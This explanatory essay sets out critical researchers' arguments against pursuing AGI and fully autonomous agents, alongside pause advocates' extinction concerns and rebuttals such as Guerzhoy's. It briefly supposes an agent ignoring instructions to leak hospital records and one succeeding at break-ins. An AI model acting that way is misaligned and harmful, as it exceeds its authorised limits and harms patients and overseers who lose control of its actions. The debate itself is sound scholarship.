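# Critical AI researchers' case against building AGI and fully autonomous agents

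## The critics, the pause advocates and the terms they dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of AI that could do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Several large AI companies say they are trying to build it. A loose group of researchers, most of whom study AI's effects on people, labour and power, think the companies should stop. They argue that AGI should not be a goal of AI research, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, meaning software that can write and run its own code beyond any limits people have set beforehand.

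Two papers stated these claims plainly in early 2025. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argued that people disagree so deeply about what AGI is that the idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argued that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control, so developers should not build agents that have complete control. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh co-wrote both papers. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, because a fully autonomous agent might do nothing except run a warehouse, and one can at least imagine a very general system that only answers questions.

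### What the words mean

Most of the systems in this dispute are built on language models, which are programs that predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text, using a procedure that compares its predictions with what actually follows and adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make later predictions slightly more accurate. Further training enables the model to answer questions and follow instructions, as ChatGPT does.

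An AI agent connects such a model to other software so that its output can do things like send an email or run a program. Mitchell and colleagues define agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". In practice, a person supplies a goal and the software works out the steps. They rank these systems on a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the highest, the only level they call "fully autonomous", the model writes and executes new code. They think systems over which people keep some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and they do not ask developers to give up everything below the highest level. They also prefer "autonomy" to "agency", because philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons, which AI systems,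 as far as anyone knows, do not have.

This section opens with a working definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define the term because they are studying the dispute over its meaning. Superintelligence is a proposed step beyond AGI, a system that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and false information. Much of the bad feeling between the critics and the pause advocates is about which deserves attention. Timnit Gebru, the best-known of the critics, told CNN that the conversation keeps drifting towards hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between states. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*,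 she complained that algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies then get less attention. The two labels sort harms by when they happen and give little indication of how bad they are. They can also overlap. If an agent ignored its instructions and leaked a hospital's records, that would be both a present harm and a small case of the loss of control that pause advocates fear.

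### Who the critics are

Gebru, a computer scientist, is the founder and executive director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* (June 2026). She also co-founded Black in AI, a non-profit that works to bring more Black researchers into the field. In September 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*).

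Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, questions the term "AI" itself as well as AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or nearly so, although people use it as if it did. She told National Geographic that companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", in remarks that Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reproduces.

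Alex Hanna, a sociologist, is DAIR's director of research. She studies how the data behind new computing systems worsen inequalities of race, gender and class, according to DAIR's page *Alex Hanna*. Truthout's page, also titled *Alex Hanna*, lists her as a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley.

Margaret Mitchell works on machine learning and its ethics. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has also written sceptically about AGI.) The Berkman Klein Center's undated profile, *Margaret Mitchell*, lists her as a researcher and Chief Ethics Scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. Nusca's *It's official* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the chip maker whose products most AI developers depend on, will buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

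Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who works on audits of AI systems and on the weaknesses of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the first author of the paper against AGI as a goal, listed the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance in New York as an affiliation in 2025. Two of that paper's sixteen authors listed Google, so the critics include people in the industry.

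Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together until December 2020. Gebru had submitted a paper for internal review, now usually called "Stochastic Parrots", which she wrote with Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. By her account, which The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?* relayed the following week, a manager asked her to recant or take her name off it. She offered to remove her name if Google explained how it had reviewed the paper and drew up a procedure for future reviews. Otherwise she would leave at a later date. Google promptly accepted what it called her resignation.

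Google disputed Gebru's account, and the disagreement has lasted. The company said she resigned, as the German daily taz recalled in *Alternativer Nobelpreis*. On her Mastodon profile, Gebru writes that Google fired her "for writing about the dangers of large language models" and for raising awareness of discrimination at work. By her own account, she had made a conditional offer to leave, so the dispute depends largely on whether an employer may treat such an offer as notice. Within about a week, 1,604 Google employees and 2,658 outside supporters had condemned what they called research censorship.

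Google investigated Mitchell soon after, in January 2021, and fired her in February, according to press reports listed in the Wikipedia article *Margaret Mitchell (scientist)*. Silicon Republic reported that she moved to Hugging Face that October to work on tools to counter bias in training datasets.

Gebru announced DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google. Four American philanthropies funded it: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The funding was meant to keep the institute independent of large technology firms, and DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) promises research free of their "pervasive influence", with an agenda that communities around the world help to set. Hanna, who came from Gebru's former team at Google, told Communications of the ACM that the institute wanted to start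 from the people the industry usually leaves out.

These critics do not oppose AI as such. DAIR's statement of belief holds that AI "is not inevitable", that its harms are preventable, and that it can be beneficial when people with varied perspectives build and deploy it deliberately. What happened at Google is fair evidence for the critics' worry about who controls research inside companies, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can define or build AGI.

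### The pause advocates

Pause advocates are a separate group from the critics. They want advanced AI development halted or slowed because they think it may end in catastrophe. They think very capable AI could arrive soon, which many of the critics dispute.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose public face is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, is the most prominent organiser of open letters on the subject, including the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. When a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024, Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) repeated the line when President Trump dismissed calls for restraint. PauseAI, a grassroots campaign that began in 2023, holds protests and lobbies politicians. It wants an international treaty to stop the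 training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that these systems are safe and under democratic control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of these organisations and the most pessimistic. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They mean the title more or less literally about superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and they think a six-month pause would be close to useless. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a Turing Award winner, signed the 2023 letter but has since put much of his effort into an alternative, AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it. His position on agents is therefore closer to Mitchell's than the usual division into two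 camps would suggest.

The pause advocates differ over how likely disaster is, how long a halt should last and whether a safer design could make one unnecessary. Outsiders often miss these differences, partly because the press tends to report a single number. In September 2026 that number came from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objected less to the figure than to journalists' assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. In the same article, Bender criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with critical voices either ignored or labelled sceptical. Her criticism of the coverage is reasonable, but Hubinger's estimate could still be right.

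### Weizenbaum's argument, and four claims to keep apart

An older argument helps clarify what these people disagree about. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's statements back into questions. People's reactions to it prompted him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an article in the MIT student newspaper.

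According to the University of St Andrews' lecture *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum objected to using AI in some situations but did not dispute that it was possible. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, said the book was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum based his argument on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is calculation, so a programmer can in principle automate it. Choosing is the product of judgement, which includes emotion and other things that cannot be reduced to mathematics. Weizenbaum argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

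This version of the prohibition depends on the claim that computers will always lack compassion, and it would lose its basis if that proved false. A stronger version would say that a defendant is owed a judge who can answer for the sentence as one person to another, however well a machine might reason. Weizenbaum seems to want the stronger conclusion while relying partly on the weaker premise, and some of today's critics do much the same.

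He also worried more broadly about what computers do to people's picture of themselves. In a passage that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, a later journal article on ELIZA and its successors, he wrote that computers had strengthened existing pressures on man towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". The St Andrews lecture also retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. The story applies fairly directly to AI, because objecting to a system only on the ground that it does not work yet invites somebody to make it work.

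With that in hand, it is possible to separate four things that people say about AGI, often in the same breath:

- Nobody has defined it. An agreed definition would answer this.
- Nobody can build it, or not by present methods. A working system would answer this, and so, up to a point, do test results along the way.
- Nobody can make it safe. The answer here would have to be a method of control or testing that holds up outside the laboratory.
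- Nobody should build it. No engineering result settles this, because it depends on what people owe one another and on who would hold the power.

The first two claims fit together awkwardly, since it is hard to prove that something is impossible without saying what it is. The fourth, that AGI should not be a goal, still matters even if the second is true, because it is about the pursuit of AGI, and companies can use money, electricity and other people's data pursuing a goal they never reach.

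The case against fully autonomous agents is different, because software that writes and runs its own code already exists and nobody can oppose it as impossible. Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly from safety, so their argument is similar in form to that of the pause advocates. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence can be built, but they say nobody should build it because nobody can yet make it safe. Solving the problem of control would remove most of their objection. It would do little to address Gebru's worry about concentrated power and might make that problem worse, because an AGI that reliably obeyed its owner would give that owner much more power.

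## 2020–2024: Whether language models understand, and whether AGI can be built

Much of the critics' scepticism about AGI goes back to an argument about whether a program can learn what words mean from text alone. It began in 2018 with a blog post, a response and a very long Twitter thread, as *To Dissect an Octopus*, a later essay on the dispute, recounts. Then Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the case that no program can. (Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University, and NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

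### The octopus

Bender and Koller define form as whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent, which might be to pass on a fact, ask for something or just be sociable. They write meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand e is to work out i, which requires a lot of inference from the listener. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", a dictionary is little help, and the sitter has to guess that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

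Suppose that two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but he starts with no English and cannot see either island. After listening for a long time, he can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. He has also noticed that some words appear in similar contexts, so one can often replace another. But if someone put a coconut among other objects in front of him, he could not tell which of them was the "coconut".

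Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B. Small talk goes well, since his replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he cannot try it out. He remembers that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so he says the same. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means, and A would notice the deception at this point if she survived the bear.

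O has seen many expressions but none of the intents behind them. The patterns in the messages reflect what A and B meant, but nothing in the cable connects the words to objects or purposes, and another ten years of listening would only give him more words. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller give a plainer version of their argument using computer code. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run one. They agree that the test is ridiculous and say that is the point, because the task is impossible due to what the training data lack. They also cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants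 in English-speaking homes learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a recording.

The argument contains a claim about meaning and a claim about performance, and one could be true without the other. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. Searle allowed that the answers might be perfect, but Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This makes their position riskier than Searle's and easier to check.

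Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they told it about the bear and the sticks, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had it continue the words "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that GPT-2 could not do this sum and that, they would argue, no pure language model could. They were wrong, because larger models trained in the same way to predict text could soon do sums like it.

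### Grounding and what is inside the network

Bender and Koller expected people to reply that a program could get its link to the world, which researchers call grounding, from somewhere else. Colleagues had pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output a program should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to recognise these tests could conceivably learn what Java means, but said it would then be learning from more than form. They took the same view of photographs, records of successful conversations and datasets in which people have labelled how two sentences relate.

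These concessions cover most of the systems people now argue about. Developers train current models on images as well as text, on people's ratings of their answers, and on whether the code they generate runs. The octopus argument, as Bender and Koller stated it, does not apply to such models, which is easy to forget when quoting it against a chatbot. This does not show that the models understand anything.

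Bender and Koller grant that a network learning to predict text forms internal representations that capture which words are similar and a fair amount of grammar. They call this a weak reflection of meaning, of no use for building a catapult. They say that to keep giving sensible replies without meaning, O, the octopus in their thought experiment, would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, because people keep having new things to say.

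But instead of memorising the messages, a learner might work out a compact description of whatever produces them, just as someone who has learned to add does not need an infinite list of sums. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto similarly responds to claims that language models lack a model of the world by noting that neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Whether a network can learn the right ones from a feasible amount of data is an open empirical question that armchair arguments about form cannot settle.

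The claim about meaning is much harder to test. Bender and Koller mention programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they can always reply this way, it is difficult to see what a system could do that would count against their claim. There are decent reasons to define understanding as requiring a speaker's intent, but under that definition, a lack of understanding no longer predicts what a system will fail at.

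### "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) built on the octopus argument to ask the more practical question of whether language models had become too big. The paper led to Gebru's departure from Google, and the pause letter cited it two years later. It lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In slides for a talk, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) gives Margaret Mitchell's name instead and credits three more collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

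The figures on energy come from earlier work by Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure is not very representative, because development included an automated search through many possible designs. They estimated that a single training run of BERT, a Google language model, used about as much energy as a flight across America. They also found that in English-to-German translation, a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing.

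Bender and colleagues cared at least as much about who suffers the environmental harm. They asked whether it was fair for ever larger English models to harm people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They also pointed out that, in the long run, using a model might take much more energy than training it.

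"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a very large collection of text can still represent a narrow range of people. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data from pages linked on Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's writers found that between 8.8 and 15 per cent were women or girls. Filtering can narrow the range further. One widely used dataset excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which probably removed much of what gay and transgender people had written for one another.

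Bender and colleagues worried most that nobody could check the training data, because developers had collected more text than anyone could describe afterwards. They called this "documentation debt". They also warned of "value-lock". A model learns from text written before a certain date, and retraining is expensive, so its output may keep repeating views that a social movement has since changed.

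The paper's name comes from its section on readers. People understand one another by guessing at beliefs and intentions, and they cannot easily stop when a program wrote the text. On this account, readers supply part of the coherence they find in it. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. As an example of the harm that misplaced trust can do, they described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

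Guerzhoy reads the parrot image as comparing modern models to n-gram models, older programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. The comparison does not hold very well. Bender and colleagues themselves say that newer models take in much longer stretches of text, and their claim that the models make no reference to meaning draws more on the octopus thought experiment than on n-grams. If the comparison did hold, it would show a real limit, because no n-gram model can add two numbers of arbitrary length.

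The paper's recommendations are milder than its reputation suggests. Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting a project, to collect only as much text as they had budgeted to document, and to ask early who might suffer if a system fails. They also suggested pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They recognized that some applications are useful, such as automatic captions for deaf people. If such applications did need large models, Bender and colleagues thought that watermarks on machine-written text or new regulation might limit the harm from other uses.

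"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was sharply critical of machines that imitate people, and called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". It did not claim that AGI was impossible. The closest it came was asking whether beating tests of understanding with ever larger models brought researchers closer to real understanding, or whether they had been "led down the garden path".

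### A proof that AGI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, both of Radboud University in the Netherlands, and a group of other cognitive and computer scientists say they have proved that training on data cannot produce a system with human-like cognition in any realistic amount of time. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists, but they claim that no practical method can find it.

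They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data are perfect and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution, D, of situations and the ways in which people behave in them. A situation s is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. From her examples she has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

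Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

This is a very weak requirement. The left side is the chance that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is what she would get by guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. She only has to succeed with some probability δ(n), not every time. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

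A problem is intractable, roughly, if the time any method needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice. To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. In Hirahara's problem, one receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short, efficient program gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.

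Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were human behaviour, test the program it produced on fresh strings, repeat this enough times, and keep the best program. Whether that program beat guessing would show whether a good program exists. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which cannot be done, so Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". However impressive it looks, they argue, it will differ from people in exponentially many situations.

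Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof lets D be nearly any distribution, although the problem describes it as a distribution of human behaviour. The supposed method only had to learn how people behave, so failing on Hirahara's labelled strings would not show that it cannot learn from people. If the method must cope with every such D, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have more or less known since the 1980s.

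Human behaviour has a lot of structure; someone playing chess, for example, makes legal moves. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can learn to label ImageNet, although programs have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than a mid-grey. The networks that learned to label ImageNet had a design that already suited natural images, and Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved a suitable design for human behaviour impossible.

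Guerzhoy also answers a possible defence of the proof, that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include the hard patterns. He replies that people write down the intermediate steps, and if the data include these steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the steps are deliberately left out, the problem is hard but artificial, like trying to predict coded messages without the key.

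Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy's criticism, which appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the same journal as their article. Van Rooij had stressed, both in the article and in a post on X, that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to draw samples from it efficiently. Guerzhoy thinks this restriction is far too weak, since it still allows strings of gibberish that no person would produce. Before the article came out, Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, had published a more careful summary of the theorem, according to which learning human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and engineers routinely make such assumptions.

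The objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. It does not show that anyone can build AGI, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. His later paper adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that talk. If producing them is intractable, then either a widely held conjecture in computer science is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument counts against the broad claim that making human-level minds is intractable, but it is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn by studying examples of human behaviour.

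Even if the proof were sound, it would apply only to imitating people. The AGI that companies want could do its tasks in ways that no person would, just as a chess program can beat every human player without playing like a human.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later results in mathematics count against the claim about performance. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

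Bender and Koller had treated arithmetic as an example of a world outside language that a system must connect its words to. They thought a pure language model could not add three and five. A defender of their argument can fairly answer that Astra is not a pure language model, given how much else goes into training such systems. But a defender who says this can no longer use the octopus thought experiment against the systems companies are building.

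Some sceptics have not changed their position. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) maintain that AGI is mathematically impossible, on different grounds from van Rooij's. They say that people, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They dismiss rising test scores, arguing that test questions leak into the training data, the tests have faults, and developers tune their systems to do well on them.

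The complaint about faulty tests is partly right. Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems. But such errors usually lower scores, since a correct answer will not match a wrong answer key. Leaked questions could explain a high test score, but they explain new mathematics poorly. In 2026 OpenAI announced "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science", and if the proofs are new and valid, they were not in any training data. Mathematicians were by then arguing about who should get the credit for such work. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a newsletter post from that argument, describes several who would not sign a declaration affirming "the humanity of authorship", because they thought that an AI system that generates a valid proof can sometimes count as its author.

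Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case about open-ended environments that are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that the past is not a reliable sample of what comes next. Mathematics is very different, since its rules don't change and a proof can be checked, so success there is weak evidence that a system could run a hospital ward. ARC-AGI-3, which puts systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, comes a little closer, but it is still a test with a score. These differences are a good reason not to infer AGI from Astra's result, though they don't give us reason to think AGI is impossible.

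The results do not refute van Rooij and colleagues either, because solving a problem that defeats most mathematicians is hardly human-like behaviour in their sense. They also write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That would be a reasonable inference from a sound theorem, but without one it is a way to discount evidence in advance.

Bender and Gebru's recent remarks have mostly been about the term "AI", press coverage and present harms. They do not address the mathematical results, and for the most part they do not need to. Bender's complaint about the term comes closest to needing to address them, because a single system that can write code, prove theorems and translate makes the label look somewhat less arbitrary than it did in 2020. However, a company can still use the label to sell many unrelated products.

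### Which arguments need the premise

If models understand, or if understanding doesn't affect what they can do, the critics lose their main reason for thinking that present methods cannot lead to AGI. They also lose much of their argument about wasted research, which assumed that larger models were a detour. Some of the harms in "Stochastic Parrots" shrink as well. For example, a better translation program would not have made the error with "good morning" that led police to arrest someone.

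Neither the argument about training data nor the worry about concentrated power depends on the premise that language models do not understand language. A system that understood every word of a biased collection of text could still pick up the bias, and might apply it more consistently. Documentation remains just as useful when a model gets better, and the worry about concentrated power gets stronger as systems become more capable.

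Bender and colleagues objected that synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody responsible for whether it is true. This objection rested partly on the idea that a model has no intentions and so cannot vouch for anything. But they also asked whether the organisation that deploys a system is accountable for what it produces, which remains a fair question even when the system is nearly always right. Someone usually needs to vouch for a medical diagnosis because the patient cannot check it, whereas a correct proof needs nobody to vouch for it because other people can check the steps.

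The argument about energy still applies, but there are now larger benefits to weigh against it. It is harder to object to the cost of a system that produces new mathematics than to spending $150,000 to raise a translation score by a tenth of a point. Critics who think the cost is still too high will have to say how much they think the mathematics is worth.

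## 2021–2026: Whether a system meant for every task can be tested

The critics have another argument against AGI, which would still apply if language models understood every word. It comes from safety engineering and goes roughly like this:

1. To show that a system is safe, someone has to test it on a stated task, under stated conditions of use.
2. A system meant for every task has neither.
3. So nobody can show that it is safe.
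4. Nobody should build a system that nobody can show to be safe.
5. So nobody should build AGI.

Step 4 is a judgement about risk, which the critics mostly assume without argument. Applied strictly, it would have ruled out the Wright brothers' flights, so it presumably covers only systems that endanger people who have not agreed to the risk.

Requiring a stated task is ordinary engineering practice. Wise and Wise (1994) defined certification as declaring a product appropriate for a particular task because it meets requirements set beforehand. Gebru knew this practice from her earlier work designing circuits. Electronic components normally come with a datasheet that lists, for example, the voltages and temperatures they can withstand. She told The Markup that her engineering experience was the basis for *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper in which she asked AI developers to document their data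 in a similar way.

### From model cards to AGI

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, extended the idea from data to models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Its "intended use" entry lists what the model is for, who should use it and which uses are out of scope. The suggested exclusions are specific, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

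However, the entry allows uses to be "as broadly or narrowly defined as the developers intend". A developer can therefore honestly write on the card that the model is for everything. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) lets developers answer either that they tailored the model to specific tasks or that they built it as "a general-purpose tool".

It is hard to say what lies outside the scope of such a tool. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) gives the example of Falcon-180B, a large language model whose card lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. This rules out no specific task and in effect leaves users to work out what the model is safe for. Some other developers do rule out specific uses, such as in safety-critical systems.

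*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes benchmarks for "general" vision or language understanding on grounds of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and her colleagues thought the benchmarks made the same mistake of treating a limited collection as complete.

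One of their two main examples is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the whole world of objects. About 45 per cent of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 1.2 per cent from India. The objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture, while in life they are often not in the middle of what a person sees.

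The other case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licences and awkward file formats. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English. Raji and colleagues say that nobody derived the list from a theory of what understanding a language involves.

They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff to show that an average score can hide whether a system is accurate enough for a particular task. Accuracy of 80 per cent may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom wants at least 99 per cent accuracy in identifying edible ones. Meanwhile, companies had begun to draw broad conclusions from average scores. In January 2021 Microsoft called a model's score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward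 general AI".

Raji and colleagues want researchers to use benchmarks for well-scoped tasks and to study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and close analysis of its errors. They set AGI itself aside and argue convincingly against reading too much into a score. But a finite test can support a conclusion about something much bigger, as an opinion poll does, if someone has drawn the sample by a sensible rule. The main problem with the museum to which they compare general benchmarks is that nobody had a rule for choosing its rooms, rather than that the rooms are limited in number, and it is not obvious what the rule would be for "every task".

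*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the tendency of companies, regulators and even critics to assume that AI products work. The researchers went through a public database of more than 800 incidents and identified 283 in which the technology itself had failed. Michigan's MIDAS program wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority continued its facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

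These systems failed even though they had narrow jobs, so a stated task does not guarantee that a system works. It does let other people show that the system has failed, because everybody agrees on what a task such as detecting fraud means. Raji and colleagues add that "fitness for intended use" is an incomplete standard, since some intended uses are impossible. For example, no program can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, however well it is engineered.

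They also called the fear of losing control of a very intelligent agent "extremely premature" because, they argued, a system has to work before it can work too well. This argument was easier to defend in 2022, before AI systems could carry out long programming tasks. It also assumes that a system must be reliable to be dangerous, but an agent that succeeds at one break-in out of ten could do a lot of damage.

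Gebru applied the argument to AGI in talks and then in print. In 2023 she gave a talk titled "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI" at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, according to doabell's *Talk by Dr. Gebru*. In a talk at Stanford, she asked why anyone would try to build "some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’*. She complained that big technology companies build as if they had one model for everything. Greenburg, in *Introduction to Dr. Timnit Gebru*, reports that she gave a similar answer to an audience question, saying that AGI has no real definition and that real science should be tightly scoped.

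The fullest version of the argument is in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which Gebru wrote with the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Most of the paper is about the ideologies they think drive the pursuit of AGI. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate systems with specific applications, but that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025) quotes a passage in which they say that nobody can devise suitable tests to find out which uses of such a system are acceptable. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

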